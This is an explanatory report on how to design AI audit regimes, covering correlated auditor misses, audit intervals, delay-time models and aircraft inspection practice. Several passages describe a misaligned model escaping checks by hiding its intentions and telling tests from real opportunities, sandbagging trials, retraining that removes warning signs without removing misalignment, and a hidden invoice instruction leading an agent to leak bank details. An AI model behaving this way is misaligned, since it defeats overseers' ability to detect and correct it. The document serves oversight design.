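Ghanem and Al-Bander cite work in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. The formula for this effective number comes from survey sampling. It gives the number of independent judges whose average verdict would vary as much as the panel's does, which is useful for putting error bars on an average score. Using the effective number as the exponent in (1 − p)^n gives the wrong escape probability. In the example with g = 0.10, ρ is 0.26 and five audits have an effective number of about 2.5. Raising the 30% miss rate to that power gives an escape probability of about 5%, half the true figure. With an unlimited number of audits, the same calculation gives about 1%, while the true figure is still 10%.

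### Grading independence instead of declaring it

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a protocol that grades an audit's independence on three axes. Principal independence depends on who controls and pays the auditor. Substrate independence depends on whether the auditor shares technology with the audited system, such as a model family, software tools or hosting. Evidence independence depends on who could have altered the records that the auditor relies on. Each axis is graded from 0 to 3, and the audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the audited company's model to check the audited system's own account of its work, the overall grade is 0. If a company will not disclose its technology, its audit cannot get more than 1 for substrate independence.

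The best-known number in the proposal, 5.9%, comes from the common-cause model. An AI agent checks purchases, and the company's internal audit team checks that agent with a second AI agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The calculation assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults and that a shared cause accounts for nine tenths of those misses, so g is 0.09. Both agents then miss about 9.01% of all faults, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. If the human team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, the audit reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed. This figure applies to two of the four types of fault in the case. The audit finds no faults of the other two types, because someone could rewrite the provider's logs and the logs do not reveal secret coordination between the agents.

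Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, and they warn readers not to treat the results as expected detection rates. When they varied the shared fraction of misses from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting rate from 0.4 to 0.8, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%, compared with 5.9% under the original inputs. The calculation also leaves out any faults the human team would find by its own testing.

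The single overall grade leaves out a lot, even within the model. An internal team that uses different technology and well-protected records gets grade 1, yet it detects 51.6% of the type of fault it is worst at finding. That is more than the 45.8% detected by an audit with grade 2 on every axis, the suggested minimum for high-risk systems. A designer should therefore ask for all three grades and treat them as a list of possible causes of shared misses until someone measures how much each one matters.

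### Twenty-seven programs and a dispute

The strongest early evidence that separate work produces shared failures comes from software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each student worked alone from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

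Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such cases. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The students made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because of the specification or because they had talked to each other.

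Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used casual methods on a small classroom exercise, with too little testing. In their own experiment with six versions, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance. They concluded that a more rigorous process could keep failures independent.

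In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because faults in unrelated parts of the code had sometimes made their programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that their critics had not tested for statistical independence and had published higher failure rates than theirs. A later NASA-led experiment, whose team included one of the critics, used 20 versions and a process close to the critics' own. It also found that failures were not independent. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation a debatable topic in 2005, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

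Knight and Leveson have the better evidence on the narrow question of independence. Their result still shows a benefit from redundancy, and they never claimed otherwise. Systems of three versions failed on average about 0.004% of the time, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for single versions. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. Similarly, a second or third audit helps, but usually much less than (1 − p)^n implies.

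Joint failures among these programs were ten times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently. That ratio does not carry over to audits, because audits miss defects far more often than these programs failed. If two audits each miss 40% of defects, they would both miss 16% if their misses were independent. They can both miss at most 40%, which is only 2.5 times as many.

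Cost used to limit the number of versions of a program, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions now that language models can write them cheaply. AI auditors are also cheap, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes.

### What agreement between language models shows

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

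Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A designer who chooses the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

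However, the 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The rate of shared misses depends only on the latter, because an auditor that reports something else has still missed the defect. Suppose two models each get 40 out of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 16 questions, but they could still give the same wrong answer on all 16, which would make agreement 100%. If they were instead wrong on the same 40 questions but never gave the same answer, agreement would be zero, even though as auditors they would miss exactly the same defects.

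A measure called *error consistency*, which Goel and colleagues describe, is closer to what a designer needs. It ignores which wrong answer a model gives and looks only at whether two models are right and wrong on the same items:

error consistency = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (1 − overlap expected by chance)

Overlap here is the share of items on which both auditors are right or both are wrong. Suppose two auditors each find 60 of 100 planted defects. By chance, they would both succeed or both fail on 52. If the actual number is 64, error consistency is (64 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.25. When the two auditors have equal miss rates, error consistency equals ρ in the formula for two audits, so a designer can use it directly. Goel and colleagues built a different measure because they wanted to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

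When one model judges another, matching wrong answers matter because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark the mistake as correct. In one case described by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% accurate and a Llama model 67% accurate. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

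*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary AI judges, which reason before answering, with Jev, a model that only returns a probability for each permitted answer. All the judges scored the same texts against the same written criteria. When Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated it, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive judges from the same vendors also repeated the errors.

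This is closer to an audit, because it starts from one judge's errors and measures how often a second judge corrects them. It still overstates the dependence for ordinary errors, since it counts only the most confident ones. Some of the "errors" may also arise because the judges read the criteria differently from the people who set the human scores. And scoring a text is a different task from searching a system for an unknown fault.

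Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a staged arrangement in which Jev passes its uncertain verdicts to a second judge. Even with the best threshold for passing them on, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. It saved money but rarely corrected the errors that mattered, because Jev made many of them with high confidence and the second judge tended to make the same ones.

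None of these studies measured the correlation between the misses of two complete AI audits. Their results make it unsafe to assume independence when all the auditors are language models, but they do not give a value for ρ or g.

### The case for many checks

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that a set of imperfect checks can be enough if they are largely independent. The essay is about *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, in future models with roughly the ability of a human expert. Developers would audit such a model at several points in its training, using many methods at once. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Monitoring would continue after release.

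According to the essay, no single method is likely to be reliable enough, but half a dozen done to a high standard should detect any potentially catastrophic misalignment in such a model. To escape them all, the model would have to keep any hint of its intentions out of its written reasoning and internal activity, and distinguish real opportunities to do harm from artificial tests. Because the methods use different kinds of evidence, there is good reason to expect that they would all miss the same problem less often than six runs of one test would.

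The chance that several audits all miss a defect depends on how often they fail for the same reason, as well as on how many there are. Six independent checks that each find a misaligned model half the time would all miss it only 1.6% of the time. If a common cause defeats all six in 10% of cases, and each check still finds the model half the time overall, they would all miss it 10.7% of the time. To get this below 1%, the developer has to show that g, the probability of such a common cause, is below 1%, and the essay offers no measurement of g.

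Trials of AI audits give mixed evidence on whether different methods catch different defects. In the UK sandbagging game, the blue team's two sets of methods each caught a different sandbagger, but in the second phase the team dropped its correct suspicion of the first one. A regime therefore needs a rule for combining results as well as a variety of methods. In the hardest group of AuditBench models, none of the twelve extra tools did much better than plain chat. This suggests that some defects are hard for many methods to find, at least when the same AI agent uses them all.

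Retraining until a model passes can also end with a misaligned model that the checks missed. Suppose that half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, that 5% of misaligned models pass every check, and that aligned models always pass. Of the models that eventually pass, 4.8% are misaligned, however many attempts each one took. If 90% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the share rises to 31%.

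The share grows if the repeated attempts weaken the checks. Each time engineers adjust the training to remove a warning sign, they may remove only the sign and leave the misalignment. If this raises the escape rate from 5% to 20%, the share goes from 4.8% to 17%. Anthropic acknowledges this risk. The essay suggests that a full set of excellent checks might survive thousands of repetitions, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of repetitions could cause failure.

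Anthropic proposes to test the whole set of checks together. Researchers who know every check would try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. Success would show that the set is inadequate, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers would have tried only a few of the many ways a model can be misaligned. Still, this is the right kind of test, because testing each check separately would provide no information about g.

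### Choices that make shared misses less likely

The most reliable way to reduce the number of defects that several audits all miss is to have each auditor look for defects differently. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes how an authority above the software teams can require them to use different languages, testing methods and analysis techniques. A regulator could similarly assign one firm to replay ordinary jobs, another to read the code and a third to try unusual conditions such as long waits. If the regulator lets the firms choose, all three may pick the cheapest method.

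Different methods usually require different access. Based on the trials, p for the idle-job fault could be as low as 0.06 for an auditor who can only submit invoices and read the decisions, and perhaps as high as 0.87 for one who reads the faulty code change. Three audits of the first kind would miss the fault 83% of the time. Two audits, one of each kind, would miss it 12% of the time if their misses are otherwise unrelated.

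Using AI models from different companies is easy, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that it helps less than it seems to. For important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander want an ordinary program with fixed rules as well. For example, a short program that looks for two payments against one invoice number does not share a language model's blind spots. But it finds only what somebody wrote it to find, so it can't replace a broader search.

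Auditors also need separate evidence. If they all read the agent's own log and it omits a payment, they will all miss that payment, whatever methods they use afterwards. One of them should get the payment records from the bank. Sharing a tool for collecting evidence can cause the same problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the maximum size the reading tool allowed. Several auditors using that tool could confirm each other's results without any of them seeing a complete file.

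Finally, the designer has to decide whether later auditors should see earlier reports. A firm that reads a clean report may spend less effort on the areas it covers, and one that reads a list of findings may look for more of the same. The AuditBench agent did both when it had summaries of Petri audits. But auditors who don't see earlier reports may repeat each other's work and leave the same areas unchecked.

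A compromise is to withhold the earlier reports until the new auditor has tested the system and recorded its findings. The regulator can then compare the two sets of findings, if it has kept an unrepaired copy of the system. Next, the auditor reads the earlier reports and spends the remaining time on untested conditions. For the invoice agent, the second firm might then notice that no job in either audit had sat idle for more than two minutes.

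## How to set the interval between audits

The invoice agent's second and third audits are nine months apart. If an update introduces a fault between them, the third audit is the first that can find it, and the fault lasts longer if that audit misses it. The designer therefore has to choose the audit interval and the detection probability together.

### How long a defect stays unfound

Suppose audits come at a regular interval T, and a defect arises at a random moment between two of them. On average it waits T/2 for the next audit. If each audit finds it with probability p, finding it takes an average of 1/p audits. The first comes after T/2 and each later one adds another T, so

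average time to detection = T/2 + (1/p − 1)T = T(1/p − 1/2)

With yearly audits, the average defect stays in place for about 2.3 years at p = 0.355, the rate for the AuditBench agent with chat access. This falls to about 1.2 years at p = 0.58, the rate with the best tool, and 0.6 years at p = 0.9. Even a perfect yearly audit leaves the average defect in place for six months. At p = 0.355, 11% of defects remain undetected after five yearly audits.

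The formula assumes that a defect stays until an audit finds it, that p is the same for every audit, that misses are independent and that an audit takes no time. It also leaves out other people who might find the defect, such as users and the company's staff, who often notice faults first. This makes the true time to discovery shorter.

Other departures from the assumptions make defects last longer. If a company holds back a large update until an audit is over, nearly the whole interval passes before the next audit can find any defect in the update, and the defect lasts about T/p on average. With yearly audits and p = 0.58, that is 1.7 years instead of 1.2.

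The effect is similar when some defects are harder to find than others. The AuditBench agent's detection rate averaged 0.60 across the animal welfare concern and the deference to users, which gives 1.2 years to detection. Calculating the time separately for each defect gives 0.6 and 3.3 years, an average of 1.9. If no audit can find some of the defects, the average time is infinite.

### How long a defect takes to do harm

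The designer has to compare the audit interval with the detection window. A two-year interval may be short enough to find a defect that does no harm for ten years, but far too long for one that does serious harm within a month.

Maintenance engineers model this with *delay time*, a concept that Christer introduced for buildings in 1976 and that Christer and Waller (1984) extended to industrial plants in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*. The model divides a part's life into two stages. The first lasts until an inspection could reveal a defect, and the second, the delay time, lasts from then until the part fails. If we treat serious harm as the failure, the delay time is the detection window.

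The window depends on the inspection method as well as the defect. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* gives the example of a car whose exhaust falls off because a bracket has rusted through. The driver has almost no warning, but a mechanic looking underneath could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. Similarly, an auditor who reads the invoice agent's code can find the idle-job fault on the day an update introduces it, while one who compares bank payments can find it only after the agent has paid somebody twice. A better method can therefore lengthen the window as well as raise p.

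Suppose every defect has a window of the same length h, and write h/T as a whole number k plus a fraction f. A window that opens at a random moment contains k audits with probability 1 − f and k + 1 with probability f. The defect escapes if all of them miss it, so

escape probability = (1 − f)(1 − p)^k + f(1 − p)^(k+1)

With a six-month window and yearly audits, h/T is 0.5, so k = 0 and f = 0.5. Half of the windows contain no audit. The other half contain one, which misses the defect 42% of the time when p = 0.58. The escape probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42, or 71%. With quarterly audits, every window contains two, so the escape probability is 0.42², or 18%.

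| Audits, with a six-month window | Escape at p = 0.355 | At p = 0.58 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 82% | 71% | 55% |
| Half-yearly | 65% | 42% | 10% |
| Quarterly | 42% | 18% | 1% |
| Monthly | 7% | 0.5% | Under 0.001% |

The monthly figures are too optimistic, because six audits in six months will probably share tools, test sets and staff. Suppose that, for this reason, every audit misses the same 10% of defects, and each still finds 58% overall. The escape probability then rises from 0.5% to 10.2% for monthly audits, but only from 18% to 21% for quarterly ones. It stays the same for yearly audits, since no window contains more than one.

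The formula also has to account for how much the window varies between defects. If half of the defects do serious harm after one month and half after eleven, the average window is still six months, but quarterly audits with p = 0.58 miss 43% of them, compared with 18% if every defect took six months. Nearly all the missed defects are the one-month ones. A designer who expects such defects should set the interval short enough to catch them, or use a faster check than an audit.

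Another weakness of fixed dates is that a company can prepare for them. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates companies that may game the schedule and compares several ways of choosing audit dates over twelve rounds. These include a single audit, an audit every third round, four audits on randomly chosen rounds, and a schedule that starts with two audits and switches to every round once an audit finds a large enough gap. Random dates surprise a company only if they stay secret, but the benchmark's main tests disclose them.

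Unpredictable audit dates make defects that nobody is hiding more likely to escape. If audits come completely at random, averaging four a year, some windows contain none, and the escape probability at p = 0.58 rises from 18% to 31%. Picking one random date within each quarter limits it to 20%.

### Better audits or more of them

When p, the chance that an audit finds a given defect, is low, improving the audit usually helps more than running it more often. Yearly audits with p = 0.3 take an average of 2.8 years to find a defect. Doubling their frequency reduces this to 1.4 years, while doubling p reduces it to 1.2. At p = 0.9, the audit has little room to improve, so running it more often helps more. Perfect yearly audits would cut the average only from 0.6 years to 0.5, while half-yearly audits with the same p would cut it to 0.3.

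Raising an audit's detection probability p does not help catch a defect whose window closes before the next audit. Even a perfect yearly audit misses half of all defects with a six-month window.

A designer can use the table to judge how much more a better audit is worth. Quarterly audits with p = 0.355 and half-yearly audits with p = 0.58 both miss about 42% of defects with a six-month window. On that measure alone, the better audit is worth twice the price of the weaker one. In practice it is worth somewhat more, because the weaker audits may share a blind spot. If a common cause makes them all miss the same 20% of defects, with the same overall p, the share of defects they miss rises to 45%. The half-yearly figure does not change, because each window contains only one audit.

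More audits also produce more false alarms to investigate. If each audit of a system without defects has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises from 19% with two audits to 72% with twelve.

Audits also take time from the people who run the system. In Wang's example, a plant develops two defects a day, each inspection finds 70% of the defects present, and each inspection or failure stops the plant for 30 minutes. Daily inspections would take more time than they saved by preventing failures, and inspecting every three weeks would allow too many failures, so Wang concludes that weekly inspections are best. The same calculation works for AI audits if the designer can quantify the loss from each audit and each escaped defect, but the loss from an escaped defect is usually much harder to estimate.

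### Time for repair, and a check on the repair

Finding a defect prevents harm only if the company repairs it before the window closes. If reporting and repair take two months, an audit has to find a defect with a six-month window in the first four months. With p = 0.58, the escape probability then rises from 18% to 34% for quarterly audits and from 0.5% to 3% for monthly audits. Speeding up repairs can therefore be cheaper than adding audits. A company can also stop the harm sooner by switching off the faulty function while engineers repair it.

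A repair may not remove the defect that an audit found. According to *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019), most analyses of delay time assume that maintenance leaves a system "as good as new". The paper instead allows for repairs that only partly restore it. If one repair in five fails and nobody notices until a later audit finds the defect again, the chance that an audit leads to a defect being removed falls from 0.58 to 0.464. With yearly audits, the average defect then lasts 1.7 years instead of 1.2.

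Retesting promptly avoids most of that delay. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors test each problem again after the company has acted on it, and record the evidence that it is gone. The retest must be able to trigger the original fault, so for the invoice agent it should leave several jobs idle for an hour. An unrepaired agent would usually pass a test of a few hundred ordinary jobs.

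A repair can also add a defect. In one case, a mistaken audit finding led to a change that broke grep. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore treats every change as a new claim that needs its own evidence. If engineers store the agent's notes permanently so that it stops losing them, the retest should also check that notes from one supplier's invoice don't turn up in another's.

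### Audits by date and audits after a change

An AI system can acquire a defect as soon as someone installs an update or adds a tool, whereas bridges and boilers wear out gradually. For example, if the company lets the invoice agent send emails, an instruction hidden in an invoice could make the agent send bank details to a stranger. New users can expose an old weakness, for instance when a foreign subsidiary starts sending invoices in a language the agent reads badly.

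Even a small risk per update adds up. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious defect, the chance that at least one does so is 12% over a quarter and 41% over a year.

Companies that buy a model from a provider do not control all of these changes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. Recent intervals can be shorter. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. On 8 October it began redirecting requests for the older model to the newer one. The older model was available for only eight weeks, so quarterly audits could have missed it entirely.

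These dates come from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which also measured how such changes affect an audit. In September 2025, models from four providers decided whether and how much to invest in a startup. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. A year later, two of the four models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the service used for the audit. Providers' documents promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

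The fourth model, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Facchini sent it the same prompts and found a different pattern of bias. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names disappeared. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable change, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference. The evidence is strongest for the pattern as a whole, since none of the nine effects had changed significantly by itself under the strictest test. Facchini also could not tell whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or had replaced it, and had no record from 2025 of which model answered.

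### What evidence can carry over

Some findings did hold when the model changed. The advantage for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, across five providers and both years. An auditor of a new version should therefore begin by testing for the old version's defects. But Facchini chose this bias because it was large and common to many models, so the result is weak evidence about whether rare defects persist.

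The size and form of a defect carry over less well from one model to the next. The older DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave elite ones about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often, but the difference in amounts fell to about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. For three of the four providers, a year also passed between the tests of the old and new models, so the change of model may not explain all of the difference.

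After a system changes, auditors can reuse the tests, the list of known defects and the records of what earlier auditors tried. They need fresh evidence for any measured rates and clean results that the change could have affected. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* asks auditors to identify those results after each change. If the invoice agent gets a new language model but keeps the code that stores its notes, the auditor should repeat the tests of how it reads invoices. The auditor probably doesn't need to repeat the test of the storage code, but does need to repeat a test of the whole agent with an idle job, because the new model may use its notes differently.

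### Choosing what triggers an audit

Auditing right after a change avoids the wait for the next scheduled audit. Suppose an auditor reads each code change to the invoice agent and finds 87% of the faults, the best rate in the harness tampering trial, and yearly audits with p = 0.58 follow as before. If misses are independent, the probability that a fault escapes both checks in a six-month window is 0.13 × 0.71, or 9%. That is half the rate for quarterly audits without code review.

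This advantage depends on the auditor hearing about every change. If the company reports only half of them, the escape probability rises to 40%. Facchini wants providers to announce changes and label every response with the model version that produced it. At the 9% false-alarm rate in the tampering trial, 52 weekly changes with one harmless edit each would also produce about five false alarms a year.

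Audits by date are still necessary, because some changes have no version number. The traffic adjustment at Anthropic that made a routing bug twenty times as harmful would not have looked like a change to the model. A designer can combine the two approaches by making a clean report expire on a fixed date, or earlier if a listed event occurs. *R-BED* recommends approvals of this kind. For the invoice agent, the listed events might be as follows.

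| Event | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|
| The provider changes or replaces the model | How the agent reads invoices and follows instructions, and one full set of idle jobs |
| Engineers change the agent's code | The change itself and every function that uses it |
| The agent gets a new tool | What it can do with the tool, including on hidden instructions |
| A new group of suppliers or users arrives | A sample of real jobs from that group |
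| The agent causes a loss or nearly does | The cause, and other places where the same fault could occur |
| Three months pass without any of these | The whole agent, with some methods that earlier auditors did not use |

The company and the auditor have to agree beforehand on how large a change must be to trigger an audit. Brundage and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on this. If every change triggers a full audit, the company will put off updates, including repairs. If the company decides alone which changes matter, it can avoid audits by calling its updates minor.

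Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of audits to how fast each part of a company changes. Governance, safety culture and incident response would get a deep assessment once or twice a year. The behaviour and settings of a deployed model would need continuous automated monitoring.

### Continuous testing and repeated looks

In continuous testing, a program sends test jobs to the system every day or every hour and raises an alarm if the results get worse. This can catch a fault within hours of when it appears, but only if the test jobs trigger it.

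Looking at the results repeatedly also raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose the agent must get at least 85% of jobs right, and the tester uses a standard statistical test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tester looks only once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the tester instead looks at five evenly spaced points as the results accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With ten looks, it is about 19%. A tester who keeps looking indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

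*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that remains valid however often the auditor checks the results. The auditor can also choose each test case based on earlier results and stop at any point.

The method treats the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, for each case, bets that the system will do worse than the required standard. If the system meets the standard, the odds never favour the auditor, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. An auditor who reports a failure only when the stake reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole audit.

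For example, suppose the required accuracy is 85%, and the auditor bets that accuracy on jobs in foreign currencies is really 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67. A right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the true accuracy is 85%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71, which equals 1. If the agent gets five of the first ten jobs wrong, the stake grows to about 24 times its starting value and the auditor can stop.

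Zhou and colleagues improve on this simple bet by letting the auditor adjust the assumed accuracy as results come in and spread the stake over many possible starting points, so that early bets on the wrong kinds of case do not use it all up.

A second series of bets tests the claim that the auditor's search has found a weak group of cases, and the system passes if the evidence against that claim is strong enough. The auditor must first examine a set number of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test has more than a 5% chance of passing a system that deserves to pass. A pass shows that the system is sound in general only if the auditor's search would eventually find any weakness that exists.

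One experiment simulated right and wrong answers to 448 difficult science questions, with lower accuracy in chemistry for some of the simulated systems. An auditor that learned where to look, using both improvements, found the weakness more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. One that already knew to look in chemistry needed only about 15 to 25 questions. No method reported a weakness in a system that had none. But the auditors with fixed plans often passed the weak systems, so even a valid pass can be misleading if the search was poor.

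They also tested the method on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but 58% of the time in its worst category. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing at the start which they were. All these auditors were automated, so the experiments do not show how well human auditors would choose their bets.

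If an auditor starts again with a stake of 1 for every new version of the system, the guarantee applies only to each version separately. Each version carries up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, which could add up to 64% over 20 versions. Keeping one stake running avoids this, because the bets remain fair as long as every version meets the standard. However, months of good results can shrink the stake so much that a new fault takes a long time to show. Dividing the stake among bets that start at different times reduces that delay. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies betting to the related problem of detecting changes in incoming data.

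### Options for a company's own auditors

Gomez and colleagues compare four options for how often to conduct internal audits, in which staff or contractors examine a company's controls and report to its board.

| Frequency | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Standard practice for high-risk areas in other industries; predictable and affordable | Findings can go out of date months before the next audit |
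| Half-yearly or quarterly | Less time for a failed control to go unnoticed | Each audit can take several weeks, and repeated requests take staff away from safety work |
| Unscheduled reviews | Quick response to an incident or a new risk, usually within 6 to 8 weeks | Limited assurance, and extra work for teams that may already be handling an incident |
| Continuous | Finds problems almost at once, with fewer requests to staff | Expensive to set up, needs rare skills and secure handling of data, and the audit software needs auditing too |

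They recommend yearly audits as a baseline, mainly for governance and stable controls. Half-yearly or quarterly audits suit the highest-risk areas and those where a serious incident has occurred. Continuous auditing would cover the technical controls that change fastest. They base these intervals on professional standards and the pace of AI development, not on measured detection rates. The delay-time formula supports the general pattern, but it also shows that an unscheduled review lasting eight weeks cannot prevent harm from a defect with a one-month window. The company therefore needs a way to restrict the system before the review ends.

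Gomez and colleagues also separate how often auditors examine an area from how often they revise the audit plan. Revising the plan takes much less work, most of it by the chief auditor. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and their guidance recommends a review every quarter. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November, it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Auditors following a plan written that summer and left unchanged for a year would have examined the wrong areas.

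## How aircraft and industrial safety systems are inspected

Aircraft engineers can calculate when to inspect a part because they know roughly how fast a crack grows and how small a crack their inspectors can find. Engineers in refineries and chemical plants make a similar calculation from how often their safety equipment fails.

### Cracks in aircraft structures

Section 25.571 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer of an airliner to assess every part of the structure that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. For most of these parts, the manufacturer must show *damage tolerance*, meaning that a damaged structure can still carry reasonable loads until somebody finds the damage. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) explains how to do this, though manufacturers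 can use other methods if the FAA accepts them.

Damage tolerance is impractical for some parts, such as landing gear, so engineers calculate a *safe life* for them instead. They test how many flights the part can survive and divide by a safety factor, whose starting value in the circular is 3. Airlines replace the part after that many flights, even if it looks sound.

Engineers use two crack sizes to schedule inspections of a damage-tolerant part. The *detectable size* is the smallest crack that the planned inspection can reliably find, read from a probability-of-detection curve. The *critical size* is the largest crack with which the part can still carry the required load. The detection window is the number of flights a crack takes to grow from the detectable size to the critical size, and the interval between repeat inspections must be shorter than this window.

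The first inspection can come later than this, because a new part should have no crack large enough to find. An FAA rule in the Federal Register (1998) added criteria for timing the first inspection. If the failure of one part could bring down the aircraft, engineers must assume that the part has the largest flaw likely to arise in manufacture or service. They then calculate how long that flaw would take to become critical. If other parts would carry the load and normal maintenance would reveal the break, they may use fatigue tests and a safety factor instead.

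Suppose a wing fitting may leave the factory with a 1 mm flaw. A crack there doubles in length every 4,000 flights, inspectors can reliably find it at 8 mm, and it becomes critical at 64 mm. The flaw needs six doublings, or 24,000 flights, to become critical. A common rule, which the US military uses, is to make the first inspection within half of that time, so the airline inspects the fitting at 12,000 flights. Growth from 8 mm to 64 mm takes another 12,000 flights, and halving this gives a repeat interval of 6,000. In general,

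repeat interval = flights from detectable to critical size / number of inspections wanted in that time

If two inspections each find 90% of cracks and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1% of cracks. They miss more if both tend to miss the same kinds of cracks.

If the inspectors find nothing at 12,000 flights, the engineers still assume the fitting has a crack just under 8 mm long. They use that length as the starting point for the next 6,000 flights, rather than treating the fitting as new. An AI regime could treat a clean audit the same way, by assuming that the system still has the worst defect the audit could have missed.

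The circular's guidance bases inspection intervals on crack growth but does not fix the divisor. ARAC (2023), a committee that advises the FAA on its rules, has since considered whether to add guidance on intervals. Engineers need some margin because their growth calculations are uncertain. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, part of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, therefore requires a damaged structure to survive longer than the planned interval. One of the handbook's examples uses an interval of 10,000 hours, a quarter of the aircraft's life. The damaged structure must withstand the highest load expected in that time, so a longer interval can require a stronger structure.

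### Light and heavy checks

How small a crack can be found depends on the kind of inspection, so each kind has its own interval. A mechanic with a torch might notice the crack in the wing fitting only once it is 32 mm long. It then becomes critical within 4,000 flights, so the mechanic has to look every 2,000 flights to have two chances to find it. An inspector who removes a panel and uses an instrument can find the crack at 8 mm and needs to check only every 6,000 flights.

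An airline can combine quick looks with instrument inspections. If each quick look finds 70% of cracks longer than 32 mm, two looks miss 9% of them. Adding two instrument inspections that together miss 1% leaves about one crack in 1,100 undetected, assuming all the misses are unrelated.

Airlines group inspection tasks into packages. Mechanics walk round the aircraft every day or so. They typically do a light hangar check every few hundred flying hours and a more thorough one, which involves opening many panels, about every two years. Perhaps every six to twelve years, they do a heavy check, stripping out much of the cabin to reach the structure behind it.

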